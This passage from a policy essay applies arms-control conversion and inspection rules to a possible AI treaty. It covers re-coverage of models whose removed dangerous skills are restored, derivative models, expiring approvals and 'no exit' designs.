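Both sides expected re-conversion to be possible under New START, and they agreed on a fixed number of inspections to check for it. Russia could inspect the four converted cruise-missile submarines six times over the life of the treaty, but no submarine more than twice. It could also inspect up to three B-1Bs on one visit a year. These few inspections were enough because restoring a submarine's tubes takes time and the navy has a limited number of submarines.

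For models, the restored copy should return to full coverage at once. It is harder to decide what to do about the other models that went through the same procedure. If a laboratory restores one model cheaply, the others may share its weakness, even if their developers did everything correctly. SALT II's type rule would return them all to full coverage. That is harsh, since one researcher could change the legal status of hundreds of models overnight. A reasonable compromise would suspend the procedure for new models immediately and give owners of existing ones a few months to pass a new test.

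A treaty could also adapt START II's rule that a bomber could be reoriented only once, by barring an owner who deliberately restores a removed skill from converting that model again. The rule could not bind strangers who restore a published copy, and it should not punish the original developer for what those strangers do.

### "The treaties limited numbers"

Conversion rules existed because states wanted to make room under a numerical limit. A treaty that imposes duties on models may set no such limit, and one could argue that conversion rules would then serve no purpose.

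The argument is too broad, because a treaty can also use conversion to decide which duties apply to an item. Look-alikes and converted B-52Hs were both subject to treaty duties, though neither counted towards a limit. An AI treaty might also set numerical limits, for example on chips or the size of training runs.

The arms treaties' tolerance for mistakes does not transfer to AI models. One bomber wrongly left out of the count under a ceiling of 700 is an error of about 0.14 per cent, but the harm from a wrongly released model cannot be measured as a share of a ceiling. Drafters can take the categories and notices from the treaties, but they would have to set their own standard of proof.

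### Harmless descendants

The descent clause would permanently cover a hospital's model for summarising patient notes if its base model was covered. SB 1047's definition of a derivative was broader and included a copy of a covered model combined with other software, which describes many ordinary products.

But testing every descendant would be worse. If a covered model had 10,000 descendants and examiners used 1 per cent of its training compute trying to restore lost skills in each, the tests would take 100 times the compute used to train the original. Presuming that descendants are covered takes almost no work, and the owners who most want their models exempted can pay for a test.

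The burden then depends on the duties that come with coverage. The hospital would hardly notice a short registration and a ban on publishing the weights, but annual inspections would lead most small users to give up or ignore the treaty. Governments could also exempt whole uses. *Article IV* provides for exemptions in medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and the CFE Treaty did not count the first 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles belonging to each state's internal security forces. A use-based exemption for models should be narrow, since the hospital's model may contain as much dangerous biological knowledge as its parent.

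Models whose weights were public before the treaty are the hard case. People who hold their descendants may never have heard of the treaty, and no registration duty will reach them all. For these models, a limit on further training would be easier to enforce than a duty on every holder to register, although it would miss modifications that need little compute.

### Procedures that go out of date

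An aircraft disabled by a cut through its fuselage in 1994 was still disabled in 2010, but an unlearning method may look sound for only a few months. Compute thresholds also become outdated.

Treaty drafters have thought more about thresholds than about procedures. Miotti and Wasil's proposal, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. SB 1047 would have assigned that review to a Californian agency from January 2027, and *Article IV* assigns it to a technical secretariat. By comparison, the CFE Treaty's first review conference took place 46 months after entry into force, and the rest were held every five years. However, the parties had to start updating the lists of equipment within 60 days of hearing about a new type or version.

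A treaty could put the standard (the skills, the passing score and the restoration budget) in its main text and leave the methods to an annex that the technical panel revises. Each approval could expire after a year or two unless the model passed again against the latest attacks. Expiry works only for a model whose weights the owner has kept private.

### No exit at all

One could conclude that covered models should never leave coverage. There would then be no exit rule to game, no disputes about confirmation, and no mistaken exits. Some proposals already take this view of AI development as a whole. Finke cites an argument that nobody should ever build AI beyond certain levels, which implies an agreement with no condition for relaxing it.

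Finke's assessment of such agreements applies fairly well to models. He rates them high on verifiability, because there is no condition to verify, but only medium on accuracy, because the restrictions may outlast the danger. He rates them low on precedent and on respect for national sovereignty. States that see no way out may be less willing to join, or more willing to cheat. He also notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end any treaty if they all consent. For a model, "no exit" would likewise mean no exit without unanimous agreement.

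The bigger problem is that under a pure descent rule, the developer in Case 4 gains nothing from removing the biology, so it will probably leave it in. Even an imperfect removal is useful, since it might stop a user who lacks the skill or patience to reverse it. The reported category addresses this better than full exit does, because it rewards the developer with lighter duties and keeps the model within reach of the rules if the removal fails.

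That would not help with publication, where "lighter duties" would soon mean none. A treaty could allow models to change category while their weights stay private, but not allow a conversion to justify releasing the weights. This rule need not be permanent from the start. Finke recommends that an agreement run for a fixed period, and that an organisation founded at the start then specify the conditions for relaxing it. The parties could do the same for individual models by allowing no exits at first, spending the first few years attacking converted models in the laboratory, and writing the exit rule once they know which conversions withstand attack.
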